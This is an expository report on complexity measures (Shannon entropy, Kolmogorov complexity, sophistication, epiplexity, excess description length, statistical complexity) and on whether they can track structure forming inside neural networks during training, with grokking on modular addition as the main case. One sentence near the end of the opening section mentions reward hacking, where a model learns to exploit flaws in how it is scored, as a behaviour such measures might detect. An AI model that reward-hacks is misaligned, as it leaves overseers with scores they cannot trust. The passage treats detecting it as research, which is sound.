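# Measuring structured versus random complexity in neural network activations during training

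## Structure, randomness and what a network in training offers to measure

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. The numbers start out random, and training corrects them in many small steps. If training works, the program can then do something orderly, such as continue a sentence or add two numbers. Physicists and computer scientists have proposed measures that should detect this kind of order and distinguish it from both monotony and noise. A researcher who computes such a measure at successive points in training hopes to see when organised structure forms in the network, perhaps before its test results improve. The two most familiar measures of information are poorly suited to this because both are highest for pure noise.

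### Three strings

Suppose one string of 10,000 binary digits is all zeros, a second records the flips of a fair coin, and a third encodes a page of English, about 2,000 letters and spaces at five digits per character. Only the English has much organisation, in its spelling, its grammar and the way its sentences depend on earlier ones.

Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, is the average unpredictability of a random variable in bits. If outcome $x$ has probability $p(x)$, then

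$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, so the coin string carries 10,000 bits. A source that emits only zeros has an entropy of 0. For English, Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text and arrived at about 1 bit per character, compared with 4.8 bits for 27 equally likely symbols. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates from language models agree with this. The page of English therefore carries roughly 2,000 bits, a fifth of the figure for the coin tosses. Even that is probably too high for long texts, because English has structure at a very long range, which lowers its entropy. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that the number of bits a language model needs per character keeps falling as it sees more of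 the preceding text, out to about 10,000 characters.

Entropy is also a property of a distribution, which someone has to choose. If we count single symbols, the string 010101010101 has maximum entropy because zeros and ones are equally common. *Algorithmic Complexity for Short Binary Strings Applied to Psychology* (2011) uses this string to show what Kolmogorov complexity adds.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. It applies to a single object and needs no probabilities. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives examples of both extremes. A program that prints the same digit 10,000 times needs to specify little more than the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. A string of coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the string itself, because fewer than one string in a thousand has a program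 more than 10 bits shorter than the string. English falls in between, so the ranking is the same as before. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so in practice people substitute the size of a file after compression with a program such as gzip. This can greatly overestimate the complexity. A very short program can generate the digits of π, but an ordinary compressor shrinks them no more than it would random digits.

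### The requirement for a two-sided measure

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, point to the lack of a complexity measure that is low for both simple and random objects and high only for objects that are neither. A measure with this property is *two-sided*. Their example is a cup of coffee with cream. One sentence describes the cup while the cream still sits on top, and one sentence is enough again after the liquids have mixed completely, although the entropy has been rising all along. Halfway through, when there are tendrils of cream in the coffee, the description is long.

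A formula can easily meet this requirement and still be nearly useless. Let $h$ be the entropy per binary digit. Then $h(1-h)$ is zero at both extremes. The page of English and a coin that lands heads 3% of the time both have $h \approx 0.2$, so both score 0.16, even though the coin's tosses are independent and have no organisation. Feldman and Crutchfield, in *Measures of Statistical Complexity*, criticise a formula of this type because it is a function of randomness alone. They conclude that a useful measure must also come with a clear account of which structures it quantifies.

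Measuring structure also requires choosing what counts as noise. Dehghani (2025), in *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure*, argues that any measure separating regularity from randomness has to begin with a coarse-graining, a rule that replaces a detailed state with a less detailed one. Sophistication, the length of the structural part of an object's shortest description, is an attempt to derive that rule from the object itself.

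### Data, activations and weights

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$ to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Layer $k$ therefore computes $x^k = \phi(W^k x^{k-1})$. The entries of $W^k$ are *weights*, the numbers that define the network and that training changes. The entries of $x^k$ are *activations*, the numbers that the network's units produce when it processes an input. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same until the next training step.

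The last layer gives each possible answer a score, and the scores convert into probabilities. The *loss* is a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct answer shrinks. At each step, training nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the loss on the training examples. Many training methods add *weight decay*, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the network at one step, and a series of checkpoints lets researchers go back and measure how something changed during training.

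Structure and noise can sit in the training data, in the activations or in the weights.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares photographs of animals with the same photographs with their pixels shuffled. The shuffled images have high entropy but contain nothing for a network to learn. The paper's measure, epiplexity, is the structural information that an observer with limited computation can extract from data.

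A network's weights store what it retains from its training data, whereas its activations are its response to a given input. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) draw this distinction in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* and warn against simply counting the bits in the stored weights. If a weight can change without affecting the loss, it holds no information about the task, however many random digits it has. They therefore measure how far they can perturb the weights before the loss rises.

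In a language model at step 0, the training text has plenty of structure, while the weights come from a random number generator and have none. The activations are somewhere in between, because a network with fixed weights turns structured input into partly structured output. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Sparse autoencoders are small auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. A separate model then described each feature in words, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions picked out the right text. In many settings, especially in the larger models, networks with random weights scored about as well as trained ones. Scores fell to near chance in a control where each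 word fragment got a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the text is a main source of the score, though the researchers leave the mechanism open. A finer statistic did separate trained from random models, because features in later layers responded to a wider range of word fragments only in the trained ones.

A high score on activations is weak evidence about learning until someone has run the same measurement on an untrained network. More generally, a measure of the data, the activations or the weights does not measure the other two. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating a result about one as a result about another.

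### Grokking and modular addition

Most tests of these measures use small networks that learn arithmetic, because researchers know what these networks end up doing. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, gave networks part of the table for an operation such as addition or division modulo 97 and trained them to fill in the blanks. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no hint that 5 comes after 4. In the best-known run, the network trained on half the table for division. Its accuracy on the training examples was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, while its accuracy on the held-out examples hardly moved for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. The paper uses "grokking" to mean generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. The delay is most pronounced when training data is barely sufficient;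 with more data, the two accuracies rise together.

The standard version is addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap round like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, on a random 30% of the pairs (about 3,830) and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and then climbed to nearly 100%.

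Two kinds of solution fit the training pairs. A *memorising* solution is in effect a lookup table, which takes about 26,000 bits to store 3,830 answers at 6.8 bits each and doesn't help with new pairs. A *generalising* solution computes the sum, but training is not guaranteed to find one. Power and colleagues trained networks on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, and even with 95% of the table the networks only memorised. They fitted the table as if it were random, although a one-line formula generates it.

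For addition, Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart and recovered its method. It places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation:

1. For a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the first set of weights converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into their sines and cosines, $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$ and so on.
2. The middle of the network multiplies these together to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle, $w_k(a+b)$. This is school trigonometry: the cosine of two added angles is the product of their cosines minus the product of their sines, and a similar rule gives the sine.
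3. The output weights give each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.
4. The network adds up the scores over all its frequencies.

The last step matters because some answers get nearly the same score when only one frequency is used. The network they studied most closely used the frequencies $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, while the correct answer scores 5.

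The evidence for this account is unusually good. Cosines of this form explain 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raises the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowers it by 70%. The solution also recurs in other networks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes checks for the same computation in newly trained networks, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features in an image-generating model that adds pictures of numbers.

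Nanda and colleagues ran the same analysis on earlier checkpoints, from the period when test accuracy was flat. They tracked a *restricted loss*, computed from the five frequencies alone, and an *excluded loss*, computed on the training data with those frequencies removed. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training data and did not use the five frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to rely on the periodic method, even though the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Weight decay removed the memorised answers only after epoch 9,400, and test performance jumped.

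*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) takes this further with a different type of network, trained on data with so many wrong labels that it scored 0.40% on the task. The researchers read the phases of the waves from its weights and used them to build an idealised network, which scored 95.8%. They infer that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. However, the researchers supplied the idealised network's form themselves, which they knew to do because others had already worked out the solution.

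### Three terms, and the reason for measuring

In this report, a *learned algorithm* is a procedure that the network's weights carry out and that works on inputs outside the training set. To count as one, it must also have been confirmed by researchers altering the network and seeing performance change as predicted. A *capability jump* is a steep rise in a test score over a short stretch of training, whatever its cause. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model simple enough to solve mathematically, in which fitting the data, learning the useful feature and scoring well on the test are separate events. Similar-looking curves can come from different mechanisms. A *phase transition* is a change that becomes sharper without limit as the system grows. Establishing one requires finite-size tests, which compare systems of different sizes,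 but papers on training often use the phrase for any sudden change.

Those 8,000 flat epochs are the reason an internal measure is attractive. A test score improves only once an ability works, and by then the network had already built most of it. Restricted and excluded loss did track this construction, but only because researchers had reverse-engineered the finished network and knew which five frequencies to look for. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures took a lot of manual work, apply to one task, and do not predict when the jump will happen, and they call for measures that need no knowledge of the task. A two-sided measure computed on activations is one candidate. It would matter most for abilities that nobody has reverse-engineered, such as reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the way it is scored.

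## Definitions based on the shortest description

Kolmogorov complexity counts structure and noise together. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) credits Kolmogorov with proposing a way to separate the two in 1973. The measure called sophistication grew out of that proposal.

### A model and a position within it

A two-part description of a string $x$ first describes a set $S$ of strings that includes $x$, called the *model*, and then specifies which member of the set $x$ is. The first part takes $K(S)$ bits, the length of the shortest program that lists the members of $S$, and the second takes $\log_2|S|$ bits. If a probability distribution $P$ is used instead of a set, the second part takes $\log_2 1/P(x)$ bits. Either way, the first part contains the regularities in $x$ and leaves the accidental detail to the second.

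Under the *minimum description length principle*, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best model of a dataset is the one that minimizes the length of the model's description plus the length of the data's description when encoded with that model. A more detailed model takes longer to describe, so it is an improvement only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model.

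Suppose there is a budget of $\alpha$ bits for the model. The *Kolmogorov structure function* gives the size of the smallest set that the budget allows:

$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log_2|S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}.$$

*Orbits as Strong Models* (Banerjee, 2026) describes the shape of the curve for a string $x$ of length $n$. The curve starts near $n$, because when the limit $\alpha$ on the model's description length is very small, the only model that fits is the set of all strings of length $n$. It reaches zero at $\alpha \approx K(x)$, where the model can be the set that contains only $x$. It never drops below the line $K(x) - \alpha$, because no two-part description can be shorter than the shortest description. Sophistication is the smallest $\alpha$ at which the curve touches this line, to within a term of order $\log n$. Past that point, each extra bit in the model shortens the second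 part by only one bit, so a longer model only moves noise from the second part into the model.

We can compare the earlier strings of 10,000 zeros and 10,000 coin tosses with a third string of the same length. To make it, someone tosses a coin 1,000 times, writes out the result ten times in a row and then flips 300 digits at random. Specifying which 300 of the 10,000 digits were flipped takes about 1,940 bits. If a simple formula takes about 40 bits, the descriptions compare as follows.

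| String | Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | This string only | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Coin tosses | All strings of 10,000 digits | 14 | 10,000 | 10,014 |
| Noisy pattern | All strings of 10,000 digits | 14 | 10,000 | 10,014 |
| Noisy pattern | Any block, ten times, 300 flips | 40 | 2,940 | 2,980 |
| Noisy pattern | This block, ten times, 300 flips | 1,040 | 1,940 | 2,980 |
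| Noisy pattern | This string only | 2,980 | 0 | 2,980 |

The zeros and the coin tosses both have a sophistication of about 14 bits, which is negligible, so the measure is two-sided. The noisy pattern scores only 40 bits, because the smallest model that gives the shortest total length allows any block. The particular block came from coin tosses, which count as noise in this measure even when they repeat.

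This makes it hard to give an example of a highly sophisticated string. If a short recipe turns random input into a string, the set of everything the recipe can produce is usually a short and adequate model of that string. Such strings do exist, although nobody can identify one. Banerjee cites a theorem that every curve of the permitted shape belongs to some string, including the extreme case in which no model helps until the budget is large enough for the whole string.

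### Why nobody can compute sophistication

The definition of sophistication refers to $K(x)$, which no algorithm can compute. A computer can run all short programs in parallel and keep track of the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. The length of that program is an upper bound on $K(x)$, but some shorter programs will still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether one of them will eventually print $x$.

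Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that every formal system has a limit $L$ such that it cannot prove $K(x) > L$ for any specific string $x$. If it could do so for a very large $L$, a program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print $x$. That program would need to contain little more than the number $L$, so it would be far shorter than $L$ bits, yet it would print a string that requires more than $L$ bits. The same limit applies to sophistication, which can exceed $K(x)$ by at most a constant. Finzi and colleagues note that $L$ is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models encode terabytes.

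One way to make the search manageable is to restrict the kind of model. Banerjee allows only sets that arise from linear symmetries, and proves that some strings whose ordinary sophistication is close to zero then have sophistication close to $K(x)$. This happens because no permitted model with a short description captures their simple structure. A search that finds no structure therefore rules out only the kind that its models can describe. The same limit applies to all practical estimates, since they all restrict the models in some way.

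A model can be long without being well organised. Elmoznino and colleagues give the example of two unrelated programs pasted together, which need a model about as long as their separate models combined. They propose measuring how much information the model of the whole adds to the models of the parts. This amount is near zero for the unrelated programs, and larger if the programs share a routine that is worth defining only when both are present.

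### Effective complexity and logical depth

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed *effective complexity* in 1996. An observer treats the object as a typical member of an ensemble $E$, a collection of possible objects, each with a probability. The effective complexity is $K(E)$, the length of the shortest description of the ensemble. It is low for the zeros, whose ensemble contains a single string, and for the coin tosses, whose ensemble gives every string the same probability.

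The main objection to effective complexity is that the result depends on who decides which regularities count. Suppose the 1,000-digit block in the noisy pattern encodes a gene, and the 300 flipped digits are copying errors. A biologist would count the block as a regularity and get 1,040 bits, while someone interested only in the repetition would get 40. The two descriptions have the same total length, so the string alone does not determine which to use. Sophistication always uses the shorter model, which here leaves out the gene. A defender can reply that every such measure needs a rule about noise and that it is better to state the rule openly. That is reasonable for an object people already understand, but with a network in training, the researcher would have to know which regularities matter before using the measure to look for them.

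*Logical depth*, which Charles Bennett proposed in 1988, is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to produce the object. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A string of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the whole string and copies it out. The digits of π are deeper because computing them takes more steps than copying, but their sophistication is close to zero because the short program is a complete model. Depth therefore measures the computation needed to produce an object, not the amount of structure in it.

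Like sophistication, depth is uncomputable, and the two are connected. Finzi and colleagues cite a result that the running time of the best program grows faster than any computable function of the string's sophistication, so it is doubtful that any object produced in a practical amount of time has much sophistication.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues trace these problems to the assumption of unlimited computing power. An observer with enough computing power could simulate cream mixing into coffee from the laws of physics and a random starting state, so even the tendrils would have a short model. A real observer cannot run that simulation and has to describe the tendrils directly.

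Simply adding a time limit to sophistication does not work. The instruction "run the following program and stop after $T$ steps" is then an acceptable model for every string, so every string gets the same low score. Finzi and colleagues instead define their measure for a random dataset $X$. They consider the set $\mathcal{P}_T$ of all programs that can, within $T$ steps, both draw samples from a probability distribution and calculate the probability of any given dataset. The best program has the shortest expected two-part description:

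$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\{|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\}.$$

The length of this program is the *epiplexity*, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$. The expected code length of the data given the program, in bits, is the *time-bounded entropy*, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$. Both are small for a simple repeating pattern. For $n$ coin tosses, $H_T$ is about $n$ and $S_T$ is at most the length of a program for the uniform distribution.

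The time limit matters most for pseudorandom sequences. A cryptographic generator might stretch a random seed of 256 bits into a million digits. The Shannon entropy of the output is still 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. But an observer without the seed has no practical way to predict the next digit. Finzi and colleagues prove that if a generator turns $k$ bits into $n$, and no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from coin tosses with an advantage greater than $\varepsilon$, then

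$$H_T \ge n - 2 - n\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad S_T \le c + n\varepsilon$$

for a constant $c$ and any polynomial time limit. Since $\varepsilon$ is negligible, almost all of the output counts as noise. The reasoning is that if a fast model could give these sequences noticeably higher probability than other strings, anyone could use it to tell them apart from coin tosses. The result rests on the conjecture that secure generators exist.

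Researchers have proved much less about data with high epiplexity. Under a similar assumption, Finzi and colleagues prove that some datasets have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as $\log n$, but this lower bound is very small, and the proof doesn't identify any such dataset. The evidence that real data contains far more structure comes from measurement.

### Two ways to estimate epiplexity

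Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the candidates. They measure the length of a network's description by counting the bits needed to reproduce its training run, because counting the bits needed to store its weights would greatly overstate that length, especially for a large network trained on little data.

The simpler method is *prequential coding*. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first training example $Z_0$ in a code based on the network's predictions, which takes $\log_2 1/P_0(Z_0)$ bits. This is the same as the loss on that example. Both sides then train on the example and move on to the next. After $M$ examples the receiver has the data as well as the trained network, and the total cost is the area under the loss curve. Subtracting the cost of the same data under the finished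 network $P_M$ leaves an estimate for the network alone:

$$|P_{\text{preq}}| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right).$$

This is the area between the loss curve and its final value. On coin tosses the loss never falls, and on a simple pattern it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both cases. A long, steady decline gives a large area. An ordinary training log is enough to calculate it, but the result is only a rule of thumb, because it is the difference between two upper bounds on the true lengths, which is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference.

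The more rigorous method uses two networks. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give the full procedure. A teacher network $Q_t$ trains on real data, while a student network $P_t$ trains only on examples that it generates itself. At each step the student produces a numbered list of candidate examples from a random number generator whose seed the receiver also has. A selection rule picks one candidate in such a way that the choice follows the teacher's distribution, and the sender transmits only its number. That takes about $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)$ bits, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. If the two agree, the first candidate will do and the message costs almost nothing. The length of the student's description is then approximately the sum over training:

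$$|P_{\text{req}}| \approx \sum_{t=0}^{M-1}\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t).$$

The receiver can rebuild the student from these messages without the teacher or the real data. Sending them would be impractical, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence. Researchers who only want the length can train the student on samples from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. In tests on text and images with networks of 100 million parameters, the length per token (a word fragment, character or pixel) was 10 to 100 times smaller than with the full prequential code, which also transmits the data.

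Finzi and colleagues found that the loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger than the teacher–student estimate, but that the two correlate well across similar datasets. Both estimates require more than one training run, because the definition is based on the best program within the time limit. The researchers therefore train networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data and look for the shortest total description at each computing budget.

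### Cellular automata, chess and photographs

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule of eight binary digits sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to take a row of 64 cells and predict its state 48 steps later, with a test set of 100 million tokens. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the networks learned quickly, so epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were both low. Under rule 30 the loss did not fall, so time-bounded entropy was maximal and there was almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces recognisable shapes that move and collide. The loss kept falling during training, and epiplexity was high. The programs that generate these datasets differ by at most eight digits, so Kolmogorov complexity cannot explain the different results.

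A further experiment with rule 54 complicates the use of epiplexity as a sign of learning. It compared networks that predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly with networks that first wrote out intermediate rows. At smaller computing budgets, the direct approach predicted better and epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because the networks learned more about the moving shapes. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step approach predicted better and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had learned the simple rule itself. A network that learns the underlying algorithm can therefore have lower epiplexity than one that learns many approximations.

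The order of the data also affects time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, whereas Shannon entropy is always the same for $X$ followed by $Y$ as for $Y$ followed by $X$. Finzi and colleagues trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on 5 billion tokens of chess games. In one version the moves came before the final board position, so a network could work out the position by following the moves. In the other the position came first, and the network had to infer how the game had reached it. The second version had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, except at small computing budgets, where the two versions did not differ. The researchers then trained 10-million-parameter networks further on 50,000 examples of new tasks. Networks from the two versions did equally well on chess puzzles, but those trained with the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.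 This fits the idea that they had learned more about board positions, although a better result on one of two tasks is modest support.

The researchers compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale photographs. Text had the highest epiplexity and the photographs the lowest, even though the photographs contained the most total information. More than 99% of that information was unpredictable pixel detail. Qiu and colleagues, using their refined method, also found more structure in text than in images, and very little in random or repetitive strings.

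Finzi and colleagues also extrapolate to larger datasets with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how loss falls with more data and larger networks. If the reducible part of the loss falls as $(D_0/D)^\beta$ with the number of training tokens $D$, then the epiplexity of a dataset of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens approaches

$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,\mathcal{D}^{1-\beta}$$

as computing power increases. With their fitted constants, this gives the following values for a trillion tokens.

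| Data | Epiplexity (billion bits) | Time-bounded entropy (billion bits) | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2,660 | 3.3% |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 5 | 3,330 | 0.15% |
| Images, 32×32 learned codes | 14 | 4,800 | 0.29% |
| Video, learned codes | 7.5 | 1,660 | 0.45% |

The learned codes represent patches of an image or video, which removes some of the pixel detail. Text has 18 times the epiplexity of the raw images. The exact ratio is not very informative, because it comes from the cruder estimator and compares text tokens with pixels, which are different units. The fitted exponent $\beta$ for raw images also ranges from 0.40 to 0.82 depending on resolution. Even so, the estimate for text is well above that for every other type of data.

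### Excess description length

Prequential coding assumes that each example is new to the network. Many training runs, including those that show grokking, repeat the same examples thousands of times. Suppose a network memorises 10,000 coin-toss labels through this repetition. Encoding the labels takes 10,000 bits on the first pass and almost none with the finished network, so the loss-curve formula would give 10,000 bits of structure for pure noise. Finzi and colleagues mostly avoid this by using each example once, and they warn that the estimate may be wrong when training and test loss diverge.

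Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the loss on held-out data instead. With $n$ training examples, $\ell_i$ the loss on example $i$ just before the network first trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ the final network's average test loss,

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

The memorised coin tosses now score 10,000 − 10,000 = 0, because the network still needs a full bit for each new label. Excess description length is non-negative on average if no training step is expected to worsen test performance, but it can be negative if the network overfits. An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the best achievable loss, which is usually unknown. The two measures converge as the dataset grows, if training comes close to that best loss.

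Epiplexity involves a search for the best program within a time limit, whereas excess description length describes one training method applied to one starting network, so a different learning rate can change the result. This specificity suits its purpose of telling whether fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) teaches a model something new or only brings out an ability it already has. Donoway and colleagues preview experiments on models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. As the dataset grew, the excess description length per token fell steadily when a model already had the ability, but rose at first when the model had to learn it.

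They also offer a simple model of sudden improvement. A task involves separate concepts, each example illustrates one at random, and the learner cannot generalise until it has seen them all. With 100 concepts this takes about 519 examples on average, and excess description length accelerates as the learner nears that point. The acceleration comes from how much of the task the examples cover, and need not involve any reorganisation inside the network.

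### A running score during training

Epiplexity scores a dataset by how much a model learns from it over an entire training run, rather than scoring the activations at one checkpoint. A researcher could still calculate either estimator up to each training step and plot the result, but the two would behave differently.

For the loss-curve estimate, let $\ell_t$ be the loss at step $t$ and let $A_t$ be the area above it so far:

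$$A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\ell_i - t\,\ell_t, \qquad A_{t+1} - A_t = (t+1)(\ell_t - \ell_{t+1}).$$

The running score rises only when the loss falls, so it cannot give an earlier warning than the loss curve it is computed from. It also gives more weight to later improvements, which could make a small late drop in loss look large.

Excess description length has the same limitation. In the modular addition task, the 3,830 training answers took about 26,000 bits to encode on the first pass, and that number is then fixed. The score at any later checkpoint is therefore 26,000 bits minus 3,830 times the current test loss. Because the test loss was flat during the 8,000 epochs in which Nanda and colleagues found the network building its periodic method, the score would have been flat too, and would then have jumped together with test performance.

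The teacher–student sum contains information that the loss curve lacks. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks reach the same loss with fewer bits, even as the number of parameters grows a hundredfold. A running total could show how much information a network has absorbed so far and when it was absorbing it fastest. But the sum can only increase. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it still includes information the network has since forgotten, and that removing this is an open problem. In grokking, the sum would still include the memorised answers after weight decay had erased them, so it would miss the simplification that accompanies the jump. The sum also describes the student, not the network trained on the real data, so a researcher would first have to check that the student groks at all, and at about the same time.

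Under the definition of epiplexity, one could treat the activations at a checkpoint as the dataset and train new networks to predict them. This would give a true epiplexity score for the activations, but it would require a series of training runs for every checkpoint, and another for an untrained network as a comparison. Apparent complexity, which is measured by blurring the activations and then compressing them with an ordinary file compressor, is a substitute that takes much less compute.

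## Definitions based on prediction, tested on data of known structure

Sophistication and epiplexity measure the length of a model. *Computational mechanics*, a framework that the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since the late 1980s, instead measures how much information about the past an ideal predictor has to store. It applies to processes that emit a sequence of symbols with statistics that stay the same over time.

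### Causal states and the ε-machine

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, set out the main definitions. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$\overleftarrow{y} \sim \overleftarrow{y}' \iff P(\overrightarrow{Y}\mid\overleftarrow{y}) = P(\overrightarrow{Y}\mid\overleftarrow{y}').$$

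Knowing the current causal state of a process is as useful for predicting its future as knowing its entire past. The *ε-machine* of a process consists of its causal states and the probabilities of emitting each symbol and moving to another state. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, so an observer who has identified the state can track it from then on.

*Statistical complexity* is the entropy of the causal states. If the process spends a fraction $\pi_i$ of its time in state $i$, then

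$$C_\mu = -\sum_i \pi_i \log_2 \pi_i,$$

which is the average number of bits needed to store the state. The *entropy rate* $h_\mu$ is the uncertainty about the next symbol that remains when the state is known. *Excess entropy* $E$ is the number of bits that the past and the future have in common. According to a theorem in *Computational Mechanics*, $E$ is never larger than $C_\mu$.

The *golden mean process* shows how the three differ. It emits zeros and ones but never two zeros in a row. After a 1, either digit is equally likely, and after a 0 the next digit is always 1. Only the last digit matters for prediction, so there are two causal states. The process spends two-thirds of its time in the state "last digit 1" and one-third in "last digit 0".

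- The statistical complexity is the entropy of a two-thirds to one-third split, 0.918 bits.
- The next digit is worth 1 bit in the first state and 0 bits in the second, so the entropy rate is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.667 bits.
- For a process that depends only on the last symbol, excess entropy is the entropy of a single symbol minus the entropy rate. Here that is 0.9183 − 0.6667, or about 0.252 bits.

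Excess entropy is much smaller than statistical complexity here because future digits carry little information about the state. If the next digit is 1, as it is two-thirds of the time, the process is equally likely to have been in either state. A predictor still has to store the state, since the next digit isn't known in advance.

| Process | Causal states | Statistical complexity | Entropy rate | Excess entropy |
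|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin that gives 1 two-thirds of the time | 1 | 0 | 0.918 | 0 |
| 010101… | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Golden mean | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.252 |
| Repeating block of 16 digits | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The biased coin and the golden mean process produce ones equally often, so a formula that uses only those frequencies, such as LMC complexity (entropy multiplied by distance from the uniform distribution), gives them the same score. Statistical complexity distinguishes them because the coin's past flips don't help predict its future ones.

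Statistical complexity is less satisfactory at the ordered end. A sequence that repeats every $P$ symbols has $P$ equally likely causal states, so it scores $\log_2 P$ bits, which has no upper limit as $P$ grows. Crutchfield and Feldman show in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* that its excess entropy is the same. A loop of 1,024 symbols scores 10 bits, about eleven times as much as the golden mean process. Only a constant sequence scores zero, so the measure is two-sided only if "complete order" means that nothing ever changes. The score is still correct as a measure of memory, because a predictor has to know its position in the loop.

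### Hidden states and beliefs

These processes are useful for calibration because a researcher who writes the process that generates the data can calculate, before training a network, what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of, and then look for it in the trained network. With modular addition, by contrast, Nanda and colleagues had to reverse-engineer a trained network to learn what structure it contained.

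Most of this work uses *hidden Markov models*. Such a model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, and an observer sees only the symbols. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the idea with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its hidden state is the position in this cycle. The best an observer can do is to hold a *belief state*, a list of probabilities for the hidden states. If $\eta$ is the current belief and the symbol $x$ arrives, the new belief is

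$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an observer starts with no information about the position. After seeing 01, the observer is certain that a random digit comes next. After seeing 10, the observer knows that the next digit is one of the two fixed digits but can't tell which. In both cases, the next digit has a 50% chance of being 1. The digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case but has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second. An ideal predictor therefore needs to distinguish pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, even if the loss scores only the next symbol.

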